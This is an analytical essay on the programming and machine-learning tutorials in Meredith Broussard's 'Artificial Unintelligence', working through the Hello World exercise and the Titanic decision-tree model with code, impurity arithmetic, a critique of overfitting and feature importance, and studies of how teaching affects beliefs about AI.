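# The programming and machine-learning tutorials in Meredith Broussard's Artificial Unintelligence

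## The book and its first program

*Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World* (MIT Press, 2018) is a book about the limits of computer technology for readers who may never have written code. Its author, Meredith Broussard, is a data journalist, by which she means someone who finds stories in numbers and uses numbers to tell stories. She was a first-year computer science student at Harvard in 1991, the year of the first website (Wilkinson, 2019, in a review titled *Artificial Unintelligence*). According to her New York University staff page, *Meredith Broussard*, she developed software at Bell Labs and later at MIT's Media Lab, edited features for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, and is now a professor of journalism. In 2025 the University of Westminster awarded her a doctorate for this book and its 2023 successor, *More Than a Glitch*. Her commentary for the degree, *Investigating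 AI* (Broussard, 2025), reprints long stretches of the book's introduction and explains what she meant by parts of it.

Broussard argues against technochauvinism, a word she coined for the assumption that technological solutions are superior to other solutions. She recommends using the correct tool for the task, which may be a computer or a book in the hands of a child on a parent's lap. In a 2020 online book chat with Lighthouse3, she said she wrote the book partly because she had sat through so many conversations about imaginary things computers would someday do. She had been hearing the same empty promises for decades. By her count from Google Scholar, 375 scholarly publications had used the word "technochauvinism" when she wrote the commentary.

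Broussard makes her case through a series of programming projects, and in most of them she builds software and reports what happened. The table of contents in Neural's catalogue entry, *Artificial Unintelligence*, lists twelve chapters in three parts. Part I, "How Computers Work", covers the basics of programs, data, artificial intelligence (AI) and data journalism. Part II, "When Computers Don't Work", includes her investigation of textbook shortages in Philadelphia schools, a history of AI's founders, and a ride in a self-driving car. In Part III, "Working Together", she starts a pizza-calculating company on a cross-country hackathon bus and builds software to find stories in campaign finance records.

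Two chapters are tutorials. Chapter 2, "Hello, World", follows the introduction and takes the reader through a first program. In Chapter 7, "Machine Learning: The DL on ML", the reader predicts which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. At 34 pages, it is the longest chapter in the book.

### Three ways to say hello

A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer carries out. The customary first program, "Hello, world," just displays those words. The custom comes from the C textbook by Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie of Bell Labs, and introductory classes still tend to start with the program, according to Princeton University's *In Computer Languages, Clarity Is Key*.

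Broussard's exercise produces the phrase "Hello, world" in three ways. This outline comes from Google's NotebookLM, a program for summarising documents, which she tried on the book for her commentary. She found an error in its account of another passage in the same chapter but did not correct its outline of the exercise. First, the reader types the phrase into a word processor and prints the page. The reader writes no program in this step, although the word processor is a far larger program than anything that follows.

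The second route is a single line of Python, a common programming language:

```python
print("Hello, world!")
```

The reader types this into a terminal, a window that accepts typed commands, and presses Enter. Python checks the line's grammar, then looks up the name `print`, which belongs to a ready-made routine for displaying text. The parentheses mean that the routine should run on what they contain, which here is a string, a run of characters inside quotation marks. Without the quotation marks, Python would treat `Hello` as another name to look up. The routine displays the thirteen characters in the terminal, followed by a signal to start a new line. The computer stores each character as a number, such as 72 for capital H and 33 for the exclamation mark. Python then displays its prompt again, ready for the next command.

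Readers learn as much from breaking the line on purpose as from running it. If the reader types `"Hello, wrold!"`, the computer displays the misspelling, which a person would correct. If the reader copies the line from a word processor that has turned the straight quotation marks into curly ones, Python stops with a syntax error, though a person would probably never notice the change.

The third route uses a loop, an instruction to repeat other instructions. In Python a loop for this purpose can look like this, with five as an arbitrary number of repetitions:

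```python
for i in range(5):
    print("Hello, world!")
```

Here `range(5)` supplies the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Python assigns each number to `i` in turn and runs the indented line once for each. The loop ends after 4, with five greetings on the screen. The greeting doesn't use `i`, which only keeps count. Changing the 5 to 5000 would print five thousand greetings without making the two-line program any longer.

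Which of these routes is best depends on how many copies someone wants and what they already know how to do, which illustrates Broussard's rule about tools. Typing the words is quickest for a single copy, especially for someone who would first have to install Python, but the loop is much better for five thousand.

The exercise is enough to refute the belief that the computational route is always superior, since that takes only one counterexample. It doesn't show how often the computer is the better tool, and a two-word greeting is a very unfavourable test of computers. Altschuler (2018), in *Meredith Broussard's 'Artificial Unintelligence'*, made a similar complaint about the whole book. He thought Broussard's critique would have been more persuasive had she examined some of the benefits of digital technology. Her introduction does grant that technology enhances the world in many ways, but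 only in passing.

Broussard also wants to give the reader a view of what a computer is. "It executes commands to the best of its abilities", she writes in the introduction, and then it waits for the next one. That is a fair description of the terminal session above. She adds that the computer has no sentience and no soul, which does not follow without a further premise. Altschuler supplies one by comparing her to the philosopher John Searle, who held that the symbols inside a computer have no meaning except what someone outside gives them. On that view, the machine stores "Hello, world!" as thirteen numbers that are a greeting only because the reader takes them as one, and no further programming would change that. Functionalists, who think a mind consists in the right organisation of processes whatever the material, reject Searle's premise. They can accept everything Broussard writes about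 `print` and still hold that some other program might understand what it displays.

The American Library Association's review, *Artificial Unintelligence*, mentions another of Broussard's reasons for distinguishing computers from brains, which is that a brain reroutes its pathways to compensate when it loses a piece, while a computer stops working. This argument is weaker, because servers with mirrored disks keep running when one disk fails, and some brain injuries never heal. It is also unclear what resilience has to do with sentience.

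### Counting pockets

In the same chapter, Broussard turns to data, the recorded facts that programs take in. Her example is a kindergarten class that counts the pockets in the room once a week. The children are only just learning to count, so the total is always a bit off, but nobody minds because the exercise is meant for practice. Broussard argues that all data collection is like this at some level, and that any dataset will contain human and mathematical mistakes.

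The story shows that data can contain errors and that people make data, or in Broussard's phrase, that data are socially constructed. If a child misses two pockets, a program that adds up the tallies will return a total that is two too low without flagging the mistake, just as `print` displayed the misspelled greeting without flagging it. A second count can fix this error, but it does not remove the decisions behind the data. Somebody decided that pockets were worth counting, and somebody has to decide whether to include the coats on the hooks. The most anyone can do is write these decisions down where later users will see them.

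Altschuler, otherwise a critical reader, called this principle the most valuable thing in the book. The Philadelphia chapter shows what can happen when people forget it. Some schools there owned the textbooks that the standardised tests drew on, but the records were out of date and new books sat unopened in closets, as Heath (2021) recounts in her review *Artificial Unintelligence*. Anyone who trusted the database would have thought the books did not exist.

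The claim about mistakes is too strong if taken literally, since the results table of a small chess tournament can be entirely correct, but it is a good working assumption for data journalists and anyone else opening an unfamiliar file. The claim that people make data is harder to defend. Broussard uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to show how much human labour lies behind an AI system, because its makers trained it on games that people had played. But in October 2017, some months before the book came out, DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games against itself. Broussard could still call the data from those games socially constructed. According to the library association's review, she applies the term to "computer generated" data because people wrote the programs that collect it. That is true, but it weakens the principle, because the fact that people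 wrote the rules of Go does not introduce miscounts the way a roomful of five-year-olds does.

### General AI, narrow AI and machine learning

The third chapter, "Hello, AI", deals with a confusion that Broussard kept encountering when she presented her own software. In the introduction, she distinguishes general AI from narrow AI. General AI would be a machine with the range of human intelligence. She calls it "the Hollywood version", the kind that would run a robot butler or might become sentient and take over the government. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task. She writes that it is purely mathematical and that it is the kind of AI we have.

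Her concept of general AI combines breadth, the ability to handle the full range of problems that people handle, with sentience, the capacity to feel or experience. A system could have one without the other. Combining them causes no problem for a film robot, which has both, or a chess program, which has neither. But the scheme has no obvious place for a system with broad abilities and no sentience, and a reader who accepts it may take evidence against sentience as evidence against breadth.

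Broussard adds that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and that it is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence, or GOFAI. Both statements need correcting. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the label in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* for the attempt to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. Most writers still use it for that method, whether a system is meant to be general or narrow. Mind Matters (2025), for example, applies it to the older practice of building systems for selected tasks such as chess, which is close to the opposite of Broussard's usage. The software she built for the Philadelphia story is a variation on the expert system, a design popular in the 1980s and 1990s in which programmers write an expert's knowledge down as rules. That makes it a descendant of GOFAI in the usual sense,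 and it is also narrow AI.

The claim about the 1990s has some historical basis. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how the field reorganised around probability and large datasets in that decade and the early 2000s, after a long run of techniques that worked impressively on toy problems and failed at practical scale. But DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, still set out to build general AI, and both were well known when the book appeared.

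Machine learning, the approach that came out of the reorganisation, fits a program's behaviour to data instead of having people write every rule by hand. The fitted program, called a model, uses facts about a case to make a prediction. Broussard classes all of this as narrow AI. She finds the name "machine learning" unfortunate and admits that even to her it suggests a sentient being in the computer. Heath likewise observes that lay readers take it to mean something like the way a person learns. According to the library association, Broussard means that a computer can get better at the routines people have programmed it to perform, without acquiring the knowledge to perform others independently.

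In the one-line "Hello, world" program, the reader typed every character that appeared on the screen. In chapter 7 the reader also types commands for the computer to carry out, but these tell it to search a table of Titanic passengers for patterns that separate those who survived from those who died. Nobody types in the resulting rule, which depends on the table that people compiled.

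## The Titanic model, step by step

According to a press release on Newswise, the algorithm in Broussard's Titanic exercise predicts survival with 97 percent accuracy, and the fare a passenger paid was the most important factor. The World Economic Forum's *How probing the Titanic sinking demonstrates the shortcomings of AI* (2018) repeated both claims.

Both match the results of a public course, DataCamp's *Kaggle Python Tutorial on Machine Learning*. A worked copy of the course on notebook.community shows a score of 0.9776, or 871 of 891 passengers classified correctly, and importance scores of 0.329 for fare, 0.313 for sex, 0.232 for age and 0.127 for class. The score is 97 percent if truncated and 98 percent if rounded. The course's code is public, so anyone can trace where such figures come from.

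### Preparing the passenger list

The data come from Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests. The table has one row for each of 891 passengers, with columns for name, class, sex, age, fare, relatives aboard and whether the passenger survived. Kaggle lists another 418 passengers but leaves out whether they survived. Contestants predict the missing outcomes, and Kaggle scores their predictions.

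The table gives an age for only 714 of the 891 passengers, and the course fills in the other 177 with the median age, 28. James Moran, a third-class passenger who died, has no age in the original file and is listed as 28 after this step. Filling the gaps this way makes the passengers look closer in age than they were. In ugofolio, another worked copy of the course, the standard deviation of age falls from 14.5 years to 13.0. John Gilbey (2018), reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, counted messy and incomplete data among the lessons of Broussard's Titanic project, along with the point that developers' assumptions shape how a system copes with such data. Here the course assumes that a passenger of unknown age can be treated as 28, and the finished column doesn't show which ages were recorded and which were filled in.

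Next, the course turns sex into a number, 0 for men and 1 for women, because scikit-learn, the Python library that builds the tree, works on numbers. It makes no difference which sex gets the 1. Then the student chooses four features (class, sex, age and fare) and fits the model. Slightly condensed, the program looks like this:

```python
import pandas as pd
from sklearn import tree

train = pd.read_csv("train.csv")
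train["Age"] = train["Age"].fillna(train["Age"].median())
train["Sex"] = train["Sex"].map({"male": 0, "female": 1})

features = train[["Pclass", "Sex", "Age", "Fare"]].values
target = train["Survived"].values

my_tree = tree.DecisionTreeClassifier()
my_tree = my_tree.fit(features, target)

print(my_tree.feature_importances_)
print(my_tree.score(features, target))
```

`features` contains the four chosen columns, and `target` contains the column of outcomes, where 1 means the passenger survived. The `fit` command builds the tree and is the only step that deserves to be called machine learning. The last two lines print the importance scores and the accuracy.

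### How a tree picks a question

A decision tree sorts passengers by a sequence of questions about their features, such as whether the fare was above a certain amount. DataCamp's *Predicting with Decision Trees*, the chapter of the course that covers this step, outlines the procedure. All the passengers start in one group. The program tries every feature, picks the best one to split on, divides the group in two, and repeats the procedure on each part. When the splitting stops, the program predicts the majority outcome in each final group for any passenger sorted into it.

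"Best" needs a measure, and scikit-learn's default is Gini impurity. If a share *p* of a group survived, the group's impurity is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

Gini impurity is the chance that two passengers drawn at random from the group, with the first put back before the second draw, had different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone in the group lived or everyone died, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half lived and half died.

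The counts for the split by sex are in ugofolio's output, and they add up correctly to the totals for the whole table:

| Group | Survived | Died | Total | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 342 | 549 | 891 | 0.473 |
| Men | 109 | 468 | 577 | 0.306 |
| Women | 233 | 81 | 314 | 0.383 |

To judge the split, the program averages the impurities of the two new groups, weighted by their size:

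(577 × 0.306 + 314 × 0.383) / 891 = 0.333

So splitting the passengers by sex lowers the impurity from 0.473 to 0.333, a fall of 0.140. Splitting them by whether they were under 18 helps much less. Among the 714 passengers with a recorded age, 61 of 113 children and 229 of 601 adults survived, and this split lowers the impurity only from 0.482 to 0.476. Children had better odds than adults, but there were few of them and nearly half died, so knowing that a passenger was a child does little to predict whether they survived.

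A feature like fare has many more possible splits. The program sorts the passengers by fare and tests a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring values, which range from 0 to 512 pounds. None of these cut-offs works as well as sex for the first split. *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers* (2021) reports a Titanic tree built with different software and a somewhat different set of features. That tree also splits on sex first, and it predicts that all the men died. It uses only four of the six available features and classifies about 82 percent of its training passengers correctly.

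DataCamp's tree grows much larger because the code sets no limit on its depth. Scikit-learn keeps splitting each group until its members all had the same fate or are identical on all four features. For instance, after the missing ages are filled in, Lalio Todoroff and Kristo Laleff are both third-class men of 28 who paid 7.8958 pounds. Both died, but if one had lived, the tree would have misclassified someone. All 20 of its errors come from passengers who had identical features but different fates.

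### What the 97 percent measures

The program computes its score on the same 891 passengers it used to build the tree. With no limit on depth, many of the final groups can be tiny, and the tree always classifies a passenger alone in a group correctly. That doesn't mean it will correctly classify the next passenger with a similar age and fare. This problem is called overfitting, where the tree matches its training data so closely that it predicts new cases less accurately.

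A much simpler model, which predicts that every woman survives and every man dies, is right for 233 + 468 = 701 of the same passengers, or 79 percent. (Predicting that everyone dies is right 62 percent of the time.) The tree classifies 170 more passengers correctly than the model based on sex alone, but what matters is how much of that lead remains on passengers who weren't used to build the tree.

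The decision tree probably has no advantage over a rule based on sex alone when both are tested on new passengers. In pnote.eu's *Learning from disaster*, a decision tree made with a few lines of scikit-learn code scored 75 percent on Kaggle's 418 held-out passengers. It may not be the same four-feature tree, so the figure is only a guide. Speaker Deck's *How to Survive the Titanic with Machine Learning* puts the rule based on sex alone at about 77 percent. The two-point difference is about eight passengers, too few to call the simple rule better, but a model with an apparent accuracy of nearly 98 percent should have beaten that rule by a wide margin.

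The course itself addresses this problem in its next lesson, which tells students that they are "likely overfitting" and suggests that they compare the Kaggle results of the tree and the simple rule. Students then fit another tree that uses three more features, has at most ten levels of questions, and does not split groups smaller than five. Its score on the training data drops to 0.906, but DataCamp tells students that it predicts better. A later lesson adds that a score should be high but not extreme, since an extreme score is a sign of overfitting.

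Ten levels may still be too many. *Multi-rules mining algorithm for combinatorially exploded decision trees* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,309 Titanic passengers were randomly divided into training and validation data 100 times. Trees with a depth of about three did best on the validation data. The tree in bookdown's *The Decision Tree with More Predictors* scored 85 percent on its training data and 77 percent on Kaggle, so even a tree with a fairly modest training score can lose eight points on new passengers.

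The press release gives the 97 percent figure without saying which passengers the model was tested on. Neither Gilbey nor the library association's reviewer mentions overfitting, though short notices leave a lot out and Broussard's chapter may still warn of it. The release quotes her saying that no statistical prediction can be 100 percent accurate, because human beings are not statistics. That is a separate caution, since it would apply even to a perfectly tested model, and a reader who accepts it could still believe that the program would get 97 of the next 100 passengers right.

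### Was fare the most important factor?

The feature ranking has a similar weakness, but finding it takes a little more arithmetic. Scikit-learn calculates the importance scores from the same impurity measurements it used to build the tree. For each question, it multiplies the fall in impurity by the share of passengers who reach that question, then adds the result to the score of the feature used. Finally, it divides each feature's score by the total for all features so that the scores add up to 1.

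Sex contributes 0.140 at the first question and nothing after that, because every later group is all male or all female. That 0.140 is 0.313 of the total, so the total must be about 0.447. Fare contributes about 0.147, slightly more than sex, and all of it comes from later questions, where the groups are smaller. A feature with many values, like fare, can keep providing new cut-offs long after a feature with two values, like sex, can no longer divide the groups.

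The restrained tree in ugofolio shows how much fare's lead depends on those later questions:

| Feature | Unrestricted tree | Restrained tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | 0.329 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.313 | 0.416 |
| Age | 0.232 | 0.179 |
| Class | 0.127 | 0.141 |
| Three added features | not used | 0.084 |

Sex moves into first place, although its credit is still 0.140. The total has shrunk to about 0.336, and fare's credit has dropped from 0.147 to 0.060. The three added features together receive only 0.028, so they can explain at most part of fare's loss. Most of fare's lead over the other features evidently came from fine subdivisions that the limits on the tree prevent.

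scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a page of the library's own documentation, demonstrates the fault directly, and it happens to use Titanic data. The developers added two columns of random values to the passenger list. One had three possible values and the other had a different number for every passenger. Neither had anything to do with survival. They then fitted a random forest, a collection of many trees that vote on each prediction, and kept some passengers back for testing. The forest scored 1.000 on its training data and 0.814 on the held-out passengers.

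The impurity-based measure ranked the column of unique random numbers among the most important features. The developers give two reasons. The measure favours features with many distinct values, which offer more places to split. It also relies on the training data, so it rates a feature as important for helping the model memorise those passengers, even if the feature is useless for predicting whether other passengers survived.

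They recommend permutation importance instead. They took the held-out passengers, shuffled the values in a single column so that each passenger received somebody else's, and measured how far the forest's accuracy fell, repeating the shuffle ten times for each column. Sex and class now ranked highest, and both random columns fell to nearly zero. When the developers required at least 20 training passengers in every final group, the forest scored 0.810 on the training data and 0.832 on the held-out data, and sex and class still ranked highest.

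The demonstration used a forest, but the fare ranking came from a single tree, so the demonstration can't supply corrected importance scores for that tree. Single trees can have the same fault, though. In the experiment with 1,309 passengers, the more meaningless features the researchers added, the more of them ended up in the tree. Other kinds of model don't put fare first either. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library for explaining predictions, includes a Titanic model that builds its trees one after another and adds up their outputs. In that model, being female scores 0.428, travelling third class scores 0.195, and fare ranks no higher than fourth.

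Money still seems to have mattered, since class was largely a matter of money and comes second in the held-out test. Class and fare also overlap, so any division of credit between them is somewhat arbitrary. When only the fares are shuffled, the model can still use class to tell rich passengers from poor ones, so the test may understate the importance of fare. The press release conflates the two when it explains the importance of fare by the better survival of first-class passengers. In the course's tree, class is a separate feature and has the lowest score of the four.

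A high fare also doesn't always mean a rich passenger. The table lists a fare of 29.125 pounds for Margaret Rice and the same for her small son Eugene, who were travelling in third class with several other children on one ticket. That appears to be the price for the whole family. Margaret Graham, alone in first class, paid 30 pounds. She survived and the two Rices died. A cut-off between 29.125 and 30 would separate them correctly, making fare appear to explain the difference, although they actually differ in class and family size.

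After correction, the tree is probably only about as accurate as a one-question rule, and the most important factor was almost certainly sex rather than fare. The example strengthens Broussard's warning against taking a computer's figures on trust, because the arithmetic here was right. The tree does match the outcomes of 871 of 891 passengers, and fare does get the most credit under scikit-learn's formula. But most readers would want to know how well the model would do with other passengers and what decided who lived, and these figures don't show either. Discovering that took further calculations on held-out data, so the example supports checking a computer's figures rather than doing without them.

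## Broussard's case for learning by building

Broussard doesn't need the Titanic model to be good at predicting who survived. What matters to her is that the reader built it, because someone who has typed in the commands knows what went into the program. She never sets this out as a formal argument, but most of the parts are in the introduction that Broussard reprints in her commentary. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

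1. When people say that a child is learning, they assume that someone is there to learn. The phrase "machine learning" carries that suggestion over to computers.
2. Anyone who has fitted a model has gone through the operations that produce it, such as filling in missing ages, choosing features and searching for the questions that best separate survivors from the dead.
3. Those operations account for everything the finished model does, and none of them calls for a sentient being inside the computer.
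4. The name is therefore misleading.
5. People who see this can question the systems that make decisions about them, and sometimes refuse them.

In a 2019 conference talk, Broussard quoted the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning, according to Sourcegraph's write-up, *Strange Loop 2019*. Under this definition, a machine learns if experience reliably improves its performance at a task. In the Titanic exercise, the task is predicting survival, the experience is the passenger list, and the performance is the share of correct predictions, so a program can meet the definition without being aware that a ship sank.

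The reader may not have seen every operation, because the `fit` command performs nearly all of them in one line, and someone can type it without knowing how the program chooses a split. Still, a patient reader can check the first split by hand. Broussard's argument depends on readers understanding the model, and building one is a good way to start.

If a reader fits a model and finds no mind among its parts, that proves little by itself about whether the model has one. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only pieces that push one another. He concluded that no mechanism could explain perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells, and people do perceive things. The better reason to deny that a decision tree has a mind is that sorting passengers and taking a majority fully explain what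 it does, though the question is harder for language models.

Building AI software doesn't always dispel the impression that it is sentient. Broussard has written such software for years and knows there is no sentient being in it, but the name "artificial intelligence" still suggests one to her.

Broussard's practical conclusion, that people should question and sometimes refuse technology, hardly depends on computers lacking minds. Defendants can appeal a judge's decision even though the judge has a mind. To challenge a computer's risk score, they need to know who chose the data and what the program ignores. Fitting a model also teaches readers that people make these choices, since they have themselves entered 28 as the age of 177 strangers. Broussard hopes that such readers will "feel empowered to say 'no' to technology when it's not necessary". That is realistic for a classroom gadget,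 but understanding a parole score doesn't let a prisoner opt out of it.

### Jumps, lifeboats and insurance

Broussard uses the Titanic case to argue that data leave out causes, that predictions are never certain, and that using even an accurate prediction can be unjust.

Broussard's example of a missing cause is the story of Jack Thayer and Milton Long, two first-class passengers who were still aboard the Titanic near the end. In Sourcegraph's account of the talk, Long jumped straight down and died, while Thayer jumped as far out as he could and lived. No column in the data records how far anyone jumped. The Newswise press release describes their fates as having nothing to do with gender, age or fare. That is too strong, since both were still on the ship largely because they were male, which the data does record. The jump can explain only what happened after that, and the explanation relies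 on Thayer's memory.

An unrestricted decision tree could still classify both men correctly by splitting on age, since Thayer was 17 and Long was 29, just as a fare cut-off could separate Margaret Graham from the Rices.

The evacuation orders affected many more people. NotebookLM's summary of the chapter covers how individual officers interpreted them, and the historical record shows that their interpretations differed. On the port side, Second Officer Charles Lightoller allowed only women and children into the boats. On the starboard side, First Officer William Murdoch let men board when no women were waiting. Gracie (1913), in his survivor's account *The Truth About the Titanic*, titled the port chapter "Women and Children First" and the starboard chapter "Women First, but Men When There Were No Women". A man's chances therefore depended partly on which side of the ship he was on, which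 Kaggle's table doesn't record. Some editions of the passenger list give lifeboat numbers, but adding those would come close to giving the model the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

Explanations that come from outside the data also need checking. Sourcegraph's write-up says that second- and third-class passengers were locked in their corridors until first class had reached the boats. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Daniel Buckley, a third-class survivor, told the US Senate inquiry that passengers broke through a locked gate, but the British inquiry found no truth in the suggestion that anyone had hindered third-class passengers from reaching the boat deck. Second-class passengers had their own section of that deck.

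Broussard is right that even a table with every known cause would not make predictions certain. But uncertainty about individuals is a weak objection to many uses of prediction. An insurer needs to know only roughly how many passengers in each group will die, not which ones.

Insurance is the example she uses for injustice. She writes that the Titanic model could justify charging first-class passengers less for travel insurance, which would penalise people for not being rich. The size of the penalty is easy to work out. Suppose that a policy pays £1,000 if the passenger dies in a sinking like this one. The break-even price for each group is its death rate multiplied by £1,000:

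| Group | Passengers | Died | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 216 | 80 | £370 |
| Second class | 184 | 97 | £527 |
| Third class | 491 | 372 | £758 |
| Women | 314 | 81 | £258 |
| Men | 577 | 468 | £811 |

Sinkings are rare, so real premiums would be a tiny fraction of these, but the ratios would stay the same. A third-class passenger would pay about twice as much as a first-class passenger for the same cover.

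An insurer could reply that this is fair because each group pays for its own risk. At a single price of £616 for everyone, first-class passengers would pay £246 more than their cover costs. Some of them would probably go without, and the price for the rest would have to rise. Better data wouldn't answer this serious argument, but knowing why third-class passengers died helps. If the ship's layout and the handling of the evacuation put them in danger, then they are paying more because of the shipping line's failures. The missing causes therefore bear on who ought to pay, even if the death rates are exactly right.

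Broussard also claims that when pricing algorithms follow the world as it is, "women and poor and minority customers inevitably get charged more". Her own example contradicts "inevitably", since a Titanic insurer that priced by sex would charge men three times as much as women. The accuracy of those prices can't settle whether they would be just. The European Union has barred insurers from pricing by sex since December 2012, even though the sexes differ in some risks.

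### A slow and reassuring teacher

In her commentary, Broussard calls her approach immersion reporting for technology. An immersion journalist joins a community and takes the reader along while learning its ways. Broussard does this with programming, usually with herself as a character. She thinks of some projects as stunts in the tradition of the reporters Nellie Bly and Ida B. Wells. She writes the software to demonstrate a social problem, so a program can serve its purpose by disappointing its user. The drawback is that an author who builds software to make a point also chooses the example. The Titanic is a favourable one because readers already know that money and sex affected who got into a lifeboat, and they can see at once what is wrong with using the result to set prices.

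She also writes for people who are anxious about mathematics. Describing the opening chapters of *More Than a Glitch*, she says she tries to be "slow, calm, and reassuring", and that most people can follow the mathematics if they take their time. She uses domestic examples where other technology writers would use *Star Trek*, and calls this a feminist intervention. The kindergarten pockets in *Artificial Unintelligence* are a similar example.

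Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had similar hopes for explanation in 1966. His program ELIZA held typed conversations by finding a keyword in the user's sentence and fitting pieces of the sentence into a prepared reply. At the start of his paper on ELIZA, he remarked that a program loses its magic once its workings are explained plainly enough. The observer, he wrote, sees a collection of procedures, thinks "I could have written that", and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curiosities. Weizenbaum wanted his paper to have this effect on ELIZA. DataEthics notes that the program nevertheless seemed intelligent to its users, contrary to what he meant to demonstrate.

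Broussard goes further than Weizenbaum, since her reader can think "I did write that". But his remark also raises a problem for both of their arguments. If people would stop calling any program intelligent once it was explained clearly enough, their change of mind has more to do with them than with the program. It is good evidence that the program seemed magical because they did not understand it. To show that the program has no intelligence, someone still has to compare what it does with what intelligence requires.

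Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, for the London School of Economics, praised the book's accessible technical account, which she thought would help non-technical readers appreciate the limits of machine learning. She added that more scientific readers might find it too simple because, for example, it doesn't explicitly address transfer learning, in which a model trained for one task helps with another. A beginner fitting a decision tree to the Titanic data needs held-out data much more urgently than transfer learning. Aggarwal also concluded that machines will never be intelligent in the sense of having consciousness or common sense, which no exercise with a decision tree could establish.

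Gilbey, who teaches computer science, thought the book gave real insight into how AI systems work and compared reading it to travelling with a friend. Heath found that Broussard presents complex ideas in manageable pieces, but judged the book best suited to readers with some coding background. That is awkward for a book aimed at beginners, although Heath thought they could still grasp the broader concepts. The three reviewers already knew a good deal about the subject, so their praise is better evidence that the explanations are clear than that they change a newcomer's mind.

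### Does it change what people believe?

None of the studies below tested Broussard's book or a Titanic exercise, so they bear on her method only by analogy. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) give one reason to expect such teaching to matter. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, they found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it, because they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at what it did. This fits Broussard's picture of technochauvinism well, but the finding links people's knowledge of AI to their willingness to use it and doesn't show that a lesson would change either.

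Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on explanation, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch either no video or one of three short videos about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One video explained how the models generate text, one presented them as tools, and one presented them as companions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

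The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. The video about the mechanism had no detectable effect on these ratings. One reason may be that ratings of emotional capacities were already close to the bottom of the scale, averaging only 1.62 outside the companion group. Ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 4.47 and could have fallen much further, but these capacities included doing computations and remembering things, which someone who understands the mechanism might still grant. People who watched any video were also more confident in their ratings than those who watched none (4.95 against 4.47), so a lesson can make people more confident in a belief without changing it.

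Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a practical test, in which participants answered factual questions with help from a chatbot whose prepared answers sometimes contradicted themselves. Those who had watched the mechanism video accepted 57 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 percent for the whole sample. They were slightly more likely than the others to accept consistent answers, so they weren't just rejecting more answers overall. The difference is small, but it reflects the kind of scepticism Broussard wants, and it appeared without any measurable change in beliefs about minds.

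Her complaint about the name is harder to support with experiments. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to their views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, or whether AI will replace workers. Another 97 people read warnings of catastrophe and did change their views, so the questions could detect a shift. But Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether the models were sentient, and both versions of the passage used the phrase "deep learning", so both groups saw the word that bothers Broussard.

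Studies of hands-on teaching have had mixed results. *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding smart programs?* (Druga and Ko, 2021) found that children aged 7 to 12 became more sceptical of some abilities of smart devices after training models and writing programs with them. But in *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a study of preschool children who trained social robots, the younger children came to see the robots as toys that were smarter than themselves, while the older ones saw them more as people, though less smart than themselves. A robot's friendly manner may undo some of what the training teaches, a risk that doesn't arise with the table of passengers in Broussard's tutorial.

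Adults, too, can come to see AI as more human after a course. Han surveyed 23 beginners before and after a programming course that used ChatGPT, and found that they attributed more human psychology to it afterwards and trusted it more. The study had no comparison group, and the learners used a chatbot rather than building one. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), which likewise found that more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. Using a chatbot evidently doesn't give people the understanding of how it works that Broussard offers, although people who already saw a mind in ChatGPT may simply have used it more.

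The best support for her method concerns her practical aim of helping people challenge systems. Register and Ko (2020), in *Learning Machine Learning with Personal Data Helps Stakeholders Ground Advocacy Arguments in Model Mechanics*, taught learners the basics of fitting a model, giving some only facts, some an invented person's data to work with, and some their own. All then wrote letters objecting to a poorly performing model that might affect them. Those who had used their own data were better at basing their objections on how the model worked. Broussard's readers fit a model too, but their data describe strangers, the Titanic's passengers, and so are closer to the invented person's data. An exercise that priced the reader's own insurance might work better.

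## Does the lesson hold for large models?

The Titanic tree gets better at a task through experience and has no mind, so learning doesn't require one. This doesn't rule out a trained system that has a mind. A paper aeroplane shows that something can fly without an engine, but plenty of aeroplanes have engines. To extend the lesson to the large language models of 2026, Broussard needs a reason to think they share whatever makes the tree mindless.

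How people train a system, what it can do, and whether it understands or feels anything are separate questions. Someone can know exactly how DeepMind trained AlphaGo without knowing how well it plays, and they can't determine from either fact whether it feels anything when it wins.

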